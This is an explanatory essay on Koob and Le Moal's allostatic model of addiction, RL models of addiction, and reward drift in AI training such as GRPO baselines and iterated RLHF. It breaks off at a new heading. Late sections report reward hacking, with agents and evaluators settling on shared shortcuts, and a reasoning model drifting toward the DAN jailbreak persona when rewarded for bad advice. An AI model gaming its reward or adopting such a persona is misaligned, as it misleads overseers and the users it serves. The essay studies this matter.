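# Koob and Le Moal's allostatic model of addiction as an analogy for reward drift in AI agents

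## The allostatic theory of addiction and the evidence for it

The allostatic theory of addiction aims to explain how occasional drug use becomes compulsive. The neuroscientists George Koob and Michel Le Moal developed it in the late 1990s and set it out most fully in 2001. They propose that repeated doses shift the level around which the brain regulates reward and activate the brain's stress systems, until people take the drug mainly to stop feeling bad.

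AI researchers have compared the behavior of reinforcement learning (RL) agents to addiction. These programs use a numerical reward to learn which actions to take, and their designers choose the reward to measure something they want done. Drugs of abuse act directly on the brain's reward circuits, without the food or company that normally activates them. Similarly, an agent that could alter its own reward signal could collect a high reward without doing the task, which researchers call wireheading. The name recalls a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner in which rats pressed a lever to send electric current into their own brains. Koob and Le Moal were writing about people and laboratory animals.

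### Homeostasis, allostasis and the opponent process

Homeostasis keeps a bodily variable near a fixed normal level by correcting deviations from it. When body temperature drops, for example, the drop triggers shivering, which raises it again. Allostasis keeps the body stable by changing the level that it maintains. The neurobiologist Peter Sterling and the epidemiologist James Eyer worked out the idea in the 1980s to explain patterns of illness and death in the baby-boom generation. In one of their examples, the blood pressure of someone under constant demand rises before the next demand, rather than in response to a shortfall, and stays high. The higher pressure suits the demand but harms the person.

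Koob and Le Moal applied this idea to addiction in *Drug Abuse* (1997). They wrote that an organism under continued challenge uses more and more energy to maintain an apparent stability at a now pathological "set point", where one small additional challenge can cause a breakdown. *Drug Addiction, Dysregulation of Reward, and Allostasis* (2001) defined the terms. An allostatic state is a lasting deviation of a regulatory system from its normal operating level. Allostatic load is the harm to brain and body that accumulates while the deviation lasts.

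The allostatic model also builds on a 1974 proposal by the psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit that any strong feeling automatically sets off an opposing one. The a-process is the fast, pleasant response to a drug, and it follows the dose closely. The b-process is the opposing response, which starts slowly, fades slowly, and grows with each repetition. At any moment, the person feels the sum of the two. A first dose produces a large high followed by a small dip. With repeated doses the high shrinks and the dip deepens, so a single mechanism produces both tolerance and withdrawal.

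In that original form, the b-process is homeostatic because it pulls feeling back to neutral. In Koob and Le Moal's version, the next dose starts from the normal level only if the b-process has had time to die away. When doses are too close together for that, each cycle begins a little lower than the last.

### The 2001 model, step by step

A drug of abuse first activates the reward systems, chiefly the brain's own opioid peptides and the dopamine pathway from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens. Dopamine is only part of the explanation, because rats keep taking heroin and alcohol after experimenters destroy that pathway (Koob and Le Moal, 2008, *Addiction and the Brain Antireward System*).

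With repeated use, the reward systems that produced the pleasure lose function, which Koob and Le Moal call a within-system change. During withdrawal, dopamine and serotonin transmission in the nucleus accumbens falls, and opioid receptors there respond abnormally. Both the drug and ordinary rewards now give less pleasure.

Other circuits also become more active, which makes this a between-system change. One uses corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF), a peptide that triggers hormonal and behavioural responses to stress. Rats in withdrawal from alcohol, cocaine or cannabinoids release more of it in the central amygdala. Another uses dynorphin, an opioid peptide that reduces dopamine release and, unlike morphine, lowers mood. By 2008 Koob and Le Moal were grouping these and other circuits, including stress systems, as the antireward system, which limits reward and produces negative feelings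 when it is overactive. Moderate activity in this system is presumably useful, because it keeps an animal from pursuing one reward at the expense of everything else.

To explain why such a system would fail to settle down again, Koob and Le Moal point to self-reinforcing loops. CRF excites norepinephrine neurons, and norepinephrine triggers the release of more CRF. Stress hormones from the adrenal gland reduce CRF production in the hypothalamus through negative feedback, but they increase it in the amygdala.

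As the b-process grows and the next dose arrives before it has faded, the reason for taking the drug changes. People use the drug for pleasure early on and for relief later. Use for relief is negative reinforcement, which means learning to repeat an action because it removes something unpleasant. In a recent account of the model for opioids, *Neuroplasticity of the extended amygdala in opioid withdrawal and prolonged opioid abstinence*, Kaplan and Thompson (2023) describe the difference in patients' own terms: people with reward craving cannot stop once they start, while people with relief craving cannot keep themselves from starting again.

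The balance between intoxication and relief varies by drug. Cigarette smokers get very little intoxication and much relief, whereas cocaine users binge and then crash. Withdrawal also varies by setting, and cocaine-dependent patients in hospital report much milder symptoms than those living at home. Koob and Le Moal think physical symptoms such as tremor may matter little, because people relapse long after these have gone.

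To explain that last fact, Koob and Le Moal suppose that in long abstinence the reward systems remain somewhat underactive and the stress systems somewhat overactive, so that a stressful day or a familiar cue has a stronger effect than it otherwise would. Consistent with this idea, alcohol-dependent rats still drink to excess two weeks after acute withdrawal. The 2020 rat study *Protracted Abstinence From Extended Cocaine Self-Administration Is Associated With Hypodopaminergic Activity* traced reduced dopamine activity to the ventral tegmental area, where the reward pathway begins. But the most direct measure of reward function in rats usually recovers within about a week, while people relapse after months or years. That these changes last that long is more inferred than observed.

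Most people who try a drug never become addicted to it. The share who do ranges from about 9% for marijuana to 31% for tobacco. Koob and Le Moal attribute differences in risk to the drug itself and to genes, early stress and other psychiatric illness.

### Two meanings of "set point"

Koob and Le Moal use "set point" for two quantities that move in opposite directions. One is the set point for drug reward, the amount of drug effect an animal works to reach, which rises in rats with long access to cocaine. The other is what they call the "hedonic set point" in the 2008 review, the level of feeling to which a dependent person falls back between doses. In their diagram, it lies below the normal zero.

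"Reward set point" is best reserved for the level around which the system regulates, and "hedonic baseline" for how good or bad a person feels without the drug. In a heated house, the set point is the temperature on the dial and the baseline is the temperature in the room. On this theory, addiction is like turning up the dial in a house that is losing heat. Experimenters measure reward function by a threshold that rises when reward function falls, so an "elevated" reading can describe a deficit.

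The distinction matters because the theory needs a gap between the hedonic baseline and the reward set point. If the thermostat dial had dropped along with the room temperature, the person would be comfortable in the colder room and would have nothing to relieve. Koob and Le Moal keep the old zero in their diagram as a reference, and define negative reinforcement as the return from the low point to that zero. So the consistent reading is that the hedonic baseline falls while the reward set point stays where it was or rises.

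### Rats that take more each day

Until 1998, experimenters usually gave rats access to cocaine for three hours a day or less. Intake stays steady under those conditions, which helps pharmacologists but prevents the study of loss of control. In *Transition from Moderate to Excessive Drug Intake* (1998), Serge Ahmed and Koob let one group of rats press a lever for intravenous cocaine for one hour a day and another group for six. Koob (2013) reprints the result, with twelve rats in each group, in *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder*. From the fifth session on, the long-access rats took significantly more than on their first day, and their intake kept rising over 22 sessions. The short-access rats showed no such rise.

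To find out what had changed, the two researchers repeated the procedure in *Long-lasting increase in the set point for cocaine self-administration after escalation* (1999). After 22 sessions, they offered the rats four doses per injection, from 31.25 to 250 micrograms. They also cut the enforced pause after each injection to four seconds, so that a rat could take weak injections about as fast as it liked. Each rat took roughly the same total amount of cocaine whatever the dose, pressing more often when the injections were weaker. The long-access rats took nearly twice as much in total as the short-access rats. When the long-access rats went back to one hour a day, their intake fell very slowly and was still raised two months later.

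The constant total suggests a set point, since the animal appears to hold the drug's effect at a preferred level. The argument that this level had changed is based on a shift in the dose-effect curve, which plots intake against dose. Tolerance should move the curve to the right, because the rat needs a larger dose to get the old effect, while sensitization, an increased response to the same dose, should move it to the left. The long-access curve moved straight up, with more intake at every dose tested.

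This is good evidence but not conclusive. If cocaine had become half as potent, a rat defending its old level would also double its intake. But rats should then stop taking the drug at the smallest doses, and the long-access rats took more at those doses too, which counts against this explanation. Intake alone cannot distinguish a higher goal from what Koob and Le Moal call "apparent tolerance", in which the drug works as well as ever but the animal needs more of it to cancel a larger b-process.

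For this reason the threshold experiment matters more. In *Neurobiological Evidence for Hedonic Allostasis Associated with Escalating Cocaine Use* (2002), Ahmed, Paul Kenny, Koob and Athina Markou based a measurement on Olds and Milner's discovery. They placed an electrode in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract that runs through the reward system, and found the weakest current each rat would work for. Cocaine lowers this threshold for a while, and withdrawal raises it. They measured it 3 hours and 17 to 22 hours after each cocaine session, in rats with one hour's access to cocaine, rats with six hours' access, and rats with none.

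Thresholds rose from session to session only in the six-hour rats. They had not returned to normal when the next session began, so each day started with a higher threshold than the last, as in the 2001 diagram of the b-process. The rise came before the increase in cocaine intake and correlated closely with it. Later experiments found the same parallel between threshold and intake for heroin, methamphetamine and nicotine. The order of events favours the theory, but the evidence is still correlational because nobody had raised the threshold by some other means to see whether intake followed.

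Rats with access to nicotine for 21 hours every day did not escalate their intake, but rats with breaks of 24 or 48 hours between equally long sessions did. The breaks, with the withdrawal they bring, seem to have led to the escalation, since long exposure alone did not.

Long-access rats resemble people with an addiction in some ways. They will work harder for an injection when each one requires more lever presses than the last, and some keep seeking cocaine despite punishment. But in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007), which Ahmed himself co-wrote, long access did not make rats prefer cocaine to a sweet drink. Eleven rats had six hours of cocaine a day for 18 days, with a larger dose in the last five hours to speed up escalation. When they could then choose between cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, they still preferred the saccharin. Rats in the escalation experiments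 had no such alternative, so their rising intake shows that they wanted more cocaine than before, but not that they wanted it more than other rewards.

### Blocking the stress systems

If CRF helps to drive drug taking, blocking it should reduce drug taking, especially in dependent animals. In rats it largely does. Koob reviews experiments in which CRF blockers reduced anxiety-like behaviour during withdrawal from cocaine, alcohol and nicotine, and reversed the rise in reward thresholds during withdrawal from nicotine and alcohol. The clearest evidence on intake comes from alcohol. Experimenters made rats dependent by exposing them to alcohol vapour, and tested them six to eight hours after the vapour stopped. The dependent rats worked for more alcohol than non-dependent rats did, and a blocker of the CRF1 receptor reduced intake only in the dependent rats. The evidence for cocaine is less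 clear, since the same compound reduced intake in short-access rats as well as long-access ones. Blockers of the dynorphin receptor have also reduced excessive drug taking.

The results in humans were disappointing. Laura Kwako and colleagues (2015) gave the CRF1 blocker pexacerfont or a placebo to 55 anxious, alcohol-dependent patients in early abstinence. Drug levels in spinal fluid implied that pexacerfont occupied close to 90% of the receptors, but it had no effect on craving, anxiety or emotional responses. Melanie Schwandt and colleagues (2016) tested another blocker, verucerfont, in 39 anxious women with alcohol dependence. It reduced a hormonal response that depends on CRF, so it was clearly active in the body, but it did not change craving.

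One defence is that both trials measured craving over a few weeks in a clinic rather than later drinking, and that the patients had already finished acute withdrawal, when the effects in rats are clearest. This defence is limited because the blockers also worked in rats two weeks into abstinence. The trials are strong evidence against the idea that CRF, acting through this receptor, keeps alcohol craving going in people. They don't show whether dynorphin or norepinephrine does, and they aren't evidence against the loss of reward function, for which the evidence is separate.

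### Wanting without pleasure

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge attribute compulsive drug use to excessive "wanting" rather than a need for relief. They proposed their incentive-sensitization theory in 1993 and restated it in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2025). Their theory holds that the dopamine system produces "wanting", a pull towards rewards and the cues that predict them, but not the pleasure of consuming them. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes this system lastingly over-responsive, so the wanting grows even if the pleasure does not. Withdrawal is not essential to this process.

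This gives a simple explanation of why someone who feels well after years of abstinence can relapse on meeting an old dealer. The allostatic theory has to assume a lingering deficit to explain the same relapse. Robinson and Berridge can also point to the addiction-like behaviour that some patients with Parkinson's disease develop on medication that boosts dopamine.

Koob interprets the dopamine evidence differently from Robinson and Berridge. He cites scans of people with addictions in withdrawal or long abstinence, which show fewer dopamine D2 receptors and a weak response to drugs that release dopamine. He adds that in rats the usual laboratory sign of sensitization, running about more after each dose, occurs independently of escalating drug intake. Robinson and Berridge have long replied that sensitization appears mainly in places where the person has used the drug, so scans done elsewhere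 could miss it. Both views could be right, since dopamine activity could be low at rest while the response to a drug cue is abnormally strong.

Koob and Le Moal had tried to combine the two theories in 2001 by assigning them to different stages of drug use. Early on, when use is intermittent and leaves little misery behind, sensitization draws people towards the drug. As the b-process grows, relief becomes the main motive, though sensitization may return and contribute to relapse after abstinence. They also noted that a b-process that grows with every exposure is itself a kind of sensitization. Their proposal predicts that doses that leave no bad mood behind are more likely to produce sensitization. Its weakness is that almost any single case of drug taking can be explained by one mechanism or the other.

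In *Drug Addiction: Hyperkatifeia/Negative Reinforcement as a Framework for Medications Development* (2021), Koob instead assigns each process to a stage of addiction, with wanting and habit in the binge, negative emotion in withdrawal, and failing self-control in the preoccupation with the drug that comes before the next binge. "Hyperkatifeia" is his word for the intensified negative emotion of withdrawal. He describes it as an additional source of motivation for compulsive drug seeking, which is easier to reconcile with Robinson and Berridge's view than the 2001 paper was.

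## Addiction written as a learning rule

Researchers who model addiction mathematically often start from reinforcement learning, because bursts of dopamine resemble its prediction errors. Some of their models include the defining feature of Koob and Le Moal's theory, a set point that moves with drug use, while others produce compulsive drug taking without any set point.

An RL agent keeps an estimate of how much reward it can expect from each situation, or state, onwards. Later rewards count for less, so the agent multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. After each step it computes a prediction error, the difference between what it expected and what it got:

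δ = r + γV(next) − V(current)

Here r is the reward, V is the estimated value of a state and δ is the prediction error. The agent then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new result:

V(current) ← V(current) + αδ

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose α is 0.1 and a one-step task always ends with a reward of 1. The estimate rises to 0.1 after the first try and 0.19 after the second, and it levels off at 1, where δ is zero and learning stops.

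### A surge that learning cannot cancel

Dopamine neurons fire in a burst when an animal gets an unexpected reward. Once a cue reliably predicts the reward, they respond to the cue instead, much as δ does. The neuroscientist David Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), reasoned that a drug that raises dopamine directly would keep δ positive however well the animal predicted the drug. He added a surge, D, to the prediction error:

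δ = max[r + γV(next) − V(current) + D, D]

The second term in the brackets is a floor that keeps δ from falling below D, however high the estimate climbs, so each dose adds at least αD to the estimated value. If the learning rate is 0.1 and D is 1, 100 doses add at least 10, whereas the estimate for an ordinary reward of 1 levels off at 1. Without the floor, D would act like extra reward, and the estimate for a drug with an r of 1 would settle at 2.

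In Redish's simulations, even a small surge (a D of 0.025, with an r of 1) made the agent more likely to choose the drug over another reward as it gained experience, and eventually it chose the drug over larger rewards. When the cost went up, it cut back on the drug less than on ordinary rewards.

Redish's model describes runaway valuation rather than allostasis. The agent doesn't regulate any quantity around a target level, and its state doesn't worsen between doses. Redish lists tolerance and withdrawal among the things the model leaves out. The estimated value grows while the reward stays the same, which Redish notes is closer to Robinson and Berridge's "wanting". He thought it highly unlikely that the value would really grow without limit. In a variant where each dose weakened the effect of both the reward and the dopamine surge by 1%, values stayed finite and the agent behaved much as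 it had in the original model.

Redish's model predicts that blocking, a standard result in animal learning, will not occur with drugs. If an animal has learned that a tone predicts food, and then gets food after the tone and a light together, it learns little about the light because the food is no surprise. In Redish's model a drug is always a surprise, so an animal given a drug instead of food should learn about the light as well.

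Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, tested this prediction in rats. One group first took cocaine with a tone, and another took it with no signal. Both groups then took it with the tone and a light together. Afterwards, the light worked as a reward only for the second group. So, contrary to the prediction, the tone had blocked the first group from learning to associate the light with cocaine.

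In *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010) tested the idea that every dose adds value. They trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. Under Redish's model, the remaining lever should have kept gaining value, but the results did not fit that prediction.

Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, accepts both results and suggests that his model may apply only to the minority of animals that lose control over a drug. He cites Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders*, who found blocking with food but not with nicotine. This is weak support because neither group of nicotine rats clearly learned to value the second cue, including the group in which nothing should have blocked it, so there was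 little learning for blocking to prevent. Also, only seven rats showed the strong response to both cues that the model requires.

### A rising standard of comparison

In Redish's model, the drug leaves the animal's response to other rewards untouched. Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues (2009), in *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction*, wanted to explain why people with cocaine addiction respond less to them. They used a form of RL that has no discount factor and judges each reward against a running average of past rewards. For an ordinary reward, the prediction error becomes:

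δ = r + V(next) − V(current) − ρ

The level ρ is the running average plus a deviation, κ. Each dose moves κ a small fraction of the way towards a maximum, and each natural reward moves it a small fraction of the way back to zero. A drug also produces Redish's surge, D, but the agent subtracts ρ from that too. When ρ reaches D, the minimum prediction error falls to zero, so the drug's value stops growing.

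After a long history of simulated drug use, the agent undervalues ordinary rewards and keeps pressing for the drug despite a shock that deterred it earlier. It also shows blocking, since the prediction error for a familiar drug falls to nearly zero. It becomes impatient too, because it subtracts ρ for each step it waits. Suppose it can have a reward of 2 after one step or 5 after four. If ρ is 0.5, the quick reward is worth 1.5 and the later one 3, so waiting is better. If ρ is 1.5, the quick reward is worth 0.5 and the later one −1, so the quick reward is better.

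The model predicts that if the punishment comes after the drug, the agent will take the drug from the start however severe the punishment, because the floor prevents it from learning from the punishment. This prediction looks wrong even to Dezfouli and colleagues. The model also doesn't represent dose, so it cannot explain the upward shift in the dose-effect curve that Ahmed and Koob found in rats.

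Later recordings support only part of the account. The US National Institute on Drug Abuse's *Featured Paper of the Month* (2019) describes dopamine neurons in rats that had taken cocaine. The neurons responded less than usual to an unexpected reward, as the model predicts, but their firing also did not drop when an expected reward failed to arrive. Subtracting a higher level cannot make the response to a missing reward smaller, so the signal seems to have weakened in both directions instead of shifting down. People with cocaine addiction also show weaker prediction-error signals. In *How Cocaine Rewires Brain's Reward System*, Smith reports that Anna Konova and colleagues traced the weakness to the brain's response to the reward received, not to the expectation.

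Dezfouli and colleagues' ρ does move with drug use, but the agent uses it only as a standard of comparison and does nothing to bring its own condition back to ρ. It takes the drug because of the drug's high estimated value, not for relief.

### Why a lower baseline is not enough

Koob and Le Moal's explanation of relief starts from the a-process and b-process. An example with made-up numbers shows what these two processes can and cannot explain. Each dose gives an a-process of 10, and a person's feeling is a minus b. The b-process starts at zero, and after each dose b becomes 0.9b + 1.

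| Doses already taken | Feeling without the drug | Feeling with the next dose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | −1 | 9 |
| 7 | −5.2 | 4.8 |
| Very many | −10 | 0 |

This reproduces the pattern in Koob and Le Moal's diagram, but the gain from a dose is 10 in every row. A person who chose by the size of the gain would want the hundredth dose as much as the first, so a falling hedonic baseline does not by itself explain escalation.

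A more general result in RL leads to the same conclusion. Take a task that never ends, and add a constant c to every reward. The discounted total becomes:

(r₀ + c) + γ(r₁ + c) + γ²(r₂ + c) + … = (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) + c/(1 − γ)

The extra term is the same whatever the agent does. If γ is 0.9 and every reward drops by 1, the value of every state drops by 10, but the best action in each state stays the same. An agent that had already learned the task might still explore for a while, because its familiar actions would earn less reward than it had learned to predict.

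The result fails if the agent's choices affect how many rewards it collects, for example by ending the episode. Suppose an agent can stop immediately and get no reward, or work for three steps and get a reward of 2 at the end. Without discounting, it should choose to work. Subtracting 1 from the reward at every step makes the total for working −1, so the agent should stop. If every step's reward instead increases by 1, an agent that can choose when to finish may do better by never finishing.

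It also fails if the size of the shift depends on what the agent does, as in the illustration, where the doses cause the fall. Suppose b shrinks by a tenth in each period whether or not the person takes the drug. A dose brings 10 now, but the 1 it adds to b later takes away 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, for a total of 10. Someone who discounts the future would take the dose, and someone who does not would be indifferent. In either case the net value is the same for every dose, so the motive to take the drug still does not grow.

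### Reward as a return to a set point

The motive can grow if the reward depends on how far the person is from where they need to be. Keramati and Gutkin, in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014), define reward in this way. An animal has internal variables, such as temperature and blood sugar, and each has a set point. The "drive" is the distance between the animal's present state and its set points, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

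reward = drive before − drive after

Food is therefore rewarding to a hungry animal and punishing to an overfull one. Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximizes its discounted total of such rewards also minimizes its discounted total distance from the set points. The proof requires discounting. Without it, gains and losses along the way cancel out, so the total reward depends only on where the agent starts and finishes, even if it takes a dangerous detour. The framework is still in use, and *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews its extension to social needs.

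In the illustration, let the drive be the squared distance from zero. A dose then changes the drive from b² to (10 − b)², which gives a relief of 20b − 100. The relief grows with b and approaches 100, even though the dose still moves the person by 10. But the relief is −100 for the first dose, because it carries someone who already feels normal far past the set point, and it becomes positive only after seven doses. Early use therefore needs another motive, which in Koob and Le Moal's model is pleasure. The formula leaves pleasure out because it treats a high as just as bad as an equal low.

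The agent in the 2014 theory can learn to act before a disturbance even though its set points stay fixed. Sterling and Eyer considered this kind of anticipation central to allostasis. Animals that repeatedly receive alcohol after a cue learn to warm themselves when the cue appears, before the alcohol cools them, and Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learns to do the same.

In *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder*, Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017) made the set point move to explain escalation experiments by Ahmed, a co-author of the paper. In their model, cocaine raises an internal variable, probably related to dopamine activity in the nucleus accumbens, which falls again as the body clears the drug. Each infusion also raises the set point slightly, up to a maximum, and abstinence slowly lowers it. Without the drug, the internal variable always returns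 to the same low level, so the gap between it and the set point widens as the set point rises.

Intake escalates because maintaining a higher level of cocaine takes more of the drug. If the body clears a tenth of the cocaine in each interval, holding the level at 10 takes 1 unit per interval and holding it at 20 takes 2. The simulated set point recovers fully between sessions with one hour of access a day, but with six hours it does not, and intake climbs from day to day. The threshold between these two patterns in the simulations is three hours.

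With a single set of parameters, the model also reproduces the upward shift in the dose-effect curve and two features of compulsive use:

- **Punishment:** Shocks suppress drug taking in all the agents. Those with a history of long access still have a large enough gap to press occasionally, so they discover that the shocks have stopped and resume. Some of the short-access agents never press again.
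- **Relapse:** An agent that learns without cocaine in its body that the lever no longer works has not learned this for the state of being on cocaine. A single free injection puts it back in that state, and it starts pressing again.

These results depend on an agent that plans by predicting how a dose will change its internal state. Keramati and colleagues argue that an agent acting from habit would keep pressing the lever after passing the set point and then stop for too long, whereas rats space their infusions regularly even after escalation.

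Two of the model's predictions held up in rats. The first was that rats with a higher set point should start pressing at a lower dose and reach a higher maximum rate of infusion, and data from 17 rats showed that relationship. The second separates the model from earlier ones, including one by Ahmed and Koob, in which a rat presses as soon as its drug level drops to the set point. In the 2017 model, the level swings above and below the set point, more widely when doses are larger. If the dose suddenly shrinks, the next infusion leaves the level too low, and the rat should press in a quick burst to catch up. Keramati and colleagues cut the dose to an eighth partway through a session for 21 rats, and the first two gaps between infusions afterward were shorter than later ones.

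Both tests support the idea that rats regulate cocaine around a level, but neither shows that drug use moves that level. That movement was built into the model to explain escalation.

The model also requires a deficit before the first dose, because without one the dose brings negative relief, as it did at the start of the illustration. Keramati and colleagues accept this and say that their model describes people who are already vulnerable. Yet most laboratory rats learn to take cocaine, so most would have to start with a deficit. The suggested cause is the barren laboratory cage, and rats in a large, enriched colony did drink much less morphine than rats caged alone. But the explanation is hard to test because the only measure of the deficit so far is drug taking.

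Koob and Le Moal's full theory has both a moving set point and a falling baseline. *A Computational Hypothesis for Allostasis* (Levy, Levy and colleagues, 2013) puts both into equations for a simulated smoker. In the model, drug seeking shifts the reward set point and raises the baseline reward threshold, which reduces ordinary reward function. Healthier behaviour reverses both changes. The model has 21 processes that change over time, and no human measurements exist to fix their values. Levy and colleagues warn that with so many adjustable parameters, the model may be too loosely constrained.

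## What can drift in an artificial agent's reward

In an artificial agent, "reward drift" can mean that the baseline a training algorithm subtracts from each reward moves, that the source of the reward changes, or that training changes what the agent pursues while the reward stays fixed. None of these is a shifted set point in Koob and Le Moal's sense, because the agent isn't acting to keep anything at a certain level. Some researchers have built agents that do maintain such a level, or that get used to rewards. One group has used the allostatic model to limit what an AI system does.

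### When the training baseline moves

Developers often train language models with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, each answer gets a reward, and the algorithm makes the better answers more likely. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, give the formula for an answer's "advantage", which determines how strongly the algorithm encourages or discourages it:

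advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so the best answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73. (Dividing by three instead of four when calculating the standard deviation, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) does, would make it 1.5.)

| Rewards in the group | Advantage of the best answer | Advantage of the others |
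|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The baseline's effect looks like habituation. A reward of 1 has a large effect when the other answers earn 0 but no effect once they all earn 1, and then an answer needs a 2 to stand out. The baseline is set separately for each question. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an answer has to beat the other answers to the same question, however high its own reward.

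But the algorithm calculates a new mean for every group, so past rewards aren't included in it. If a model that has been earning 1s suddenly earns 0 for every answer, its advantages are zero, not negative. There is no equivalent of withdrawal, in which someone whose drug supply stops feels worse than before the first dose. The training algorithm also uses the advantage without ever giving it to the model as an input.

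The missing signal is easy to restore from outside by adding made-up answers with zero reward to a group of correct ones. *Save Your Saturated Data* calculates that with four correct answers and one made-up failure, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.45. With four failures, the advantage rises to 0.94. More failures would raise it further, but larger advantages did not lead to better performance.

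Other algorithms do carry a baseline from one step to the next, such as the value estimate V in the prediction error. An agent that expects a reward of 1 and gets 0 has a prediction error of −1. This is closer to disappointment, but it shrinks as the agent learns to expect less, without any new reward to relieve it. Subtracting a baseline also doesn't change which behaviour training favours on average. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the proof, which relies on the probabilities of all possible actions adding up to 1, so that the effects of subtracting the same baseline for every action cancel out.

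Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify tiny differences in reward, because rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 1.01 also produce an advantage of about 1.73. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) reports the same problem in a related algorithm that divides by the spread of a whole batch. As the model approached its best performance, the division turned small differences into large training signals. Removing it kept the signals small and improved results on problems outside the training set. The signal grows because of the arithmetic of the update, and the model has not become more responsive to reward, as it would have in sensitization.

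### When the source of the reward changes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. Its scores serve as the reward for training the language model. As training changes the language model, it produces answers unlike those that people compared, and the scores become less reliable. Developers can collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model, after which the same answer may earn a different reward.

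Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of this process, with a much larger model standing in for the human judges. The retrained reward models agreed better with the judge from round to round, and the judge scored the answers higher, although there was little improvement after the third round. The best results came from keeping all the earlier comparisons and restarting the language model from its original version each time. The reward signal in this study was mostly corrected towards an outside standard, whereas in Koob and Le Moal's theory the brain's own standard moves away from normal.

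A changing reward is more dangerous when the agent influences it. Yang and colleagues analyse a method in which a model answers a question several times and earns a reward for each answer that matches its own most common one. Let p be the probability of a correct answer, and treat all wrong answers as one. With three answers per question, their equation for how training changes p simplifies to:

rate of change of p ∝ p²(1 − p)²(2p − 1)

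Training pushes p towards 1 if it starts above one half and towards 0 if it starts below, in which case the model becomes more and more certain of a wrong answer. So p moves away from one half, whereas a regulated system returns to its set point after a disturbance. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, long training of this kind made the model's performance collapse. Two separately trained models that rewarded each other remained stable, and this method improved on the original models by 3.0 to 7.9% on average across seven benchmarks.

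Developers may still have good reason to change the reward during training. *EvoRS* (2026) argues that they have to, because every update to the model changes the answers that the reward system must judge. But a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), warns that an agent and its evaluator can settle on the same shortcuts if they adapt to each other without an outside check.

### When the reward is fixed but the agent changes

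Wolf and colleagues kept the reward model fixed within each round of their simulation. They used the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities two models give to the same answers, to measure how far training had moved the language model from its starting point. In the first round, once this distance passed about 200, the judge's score dropped sharply and became negative. The language model was still training on the same reward, but that reward no longer matched the judge's scores.

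*CoRe* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that generate video. With a fixed reward model, the gap between its scores for generated and real videos grew during training. When the reward model kept training alongside the generator, the gap stayed near zero.

These results show behaviour moving away from what the designers wanted, but they don't show that the models acquired a new goal. An experiment described in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) comes closer to showing that. When researchers rewarded a reasoning model for giving incorrect advice, its written reasoning more often mentioned characters such as DAN, a persona that users invented to get chatbots to ignore their safety rules. Rewarding one kind of bad answer may have strengthened a whole character that the model had learned from its training text.

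This resembles addiction in one way, because the agent's history changes the agent while the reward stays the same. But Koob and Le Moal explain the change by a deficit that the next dose relieves. These models have no such deficit, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely without one.

### Agents built to habituate

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, designed agents that get used to rewards. Their formula has three parts:

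reward = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the reward from the task, Q is the agent's current estimate of an action's value, and ρ is an "aspiration level" that the designer chooses. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ determine how much each part counts. The second part produces habituation because Q rises as the agent gets used to finding food, so the same food adds less to the total reward.

In one test, agents searched a 7-by-7 grid for food that gave a reward of 1 for every step they spent on it. The food moved to a different corner every 1,250 steps. Over 5,000 steps, the best agents with an ordinary reward collected 840 on average. Those that only habituated collected 1,483, those with only an aspiration level collected 2,669, and those with both collected 2,846.

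A simpler version with four squares, a discount factor of 0.99, an aspiration level of 0.95 and a learning rate of 0.1 shows why. An ordinary agent that stays at the food comes to value it at 100, because the agent counts all future rewards. An agent with both extra parts values the food at only 1.04. When the food disappears, the ordinary agent gets a reward of 0. Its estimate falls only to 99.9 on the first empty visit, so it stays for a long time. The other agent gets a reward of about −2 and its estimate falls to 0.84, so it soon looks elsewhere.

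For this second agent, losing an old reward is worse than never having had one, which is the closest parallel to withdrawal in these experiments. But withdrawal draws people back to the drug, while the negative reward makes the agent abandon the old location.

The aspiration level is a constant subtracted from every reward, so it would not change the best behaviour in an endless task. It helps during learning by making familiar squares look worse than untried ones, but it can also hinder learning when food is scarce. In a 13-by-13 grid, the simulation sent agents back to the start after every meal. Agents with only an aspiration level kept lowering their estimates of the value of the starting squares, until one began to avoid the food that sent it there. From the square next to the food, its learned route took three steps instead of one. Lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through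 the agents' lives improved their results.

### Agents with needs

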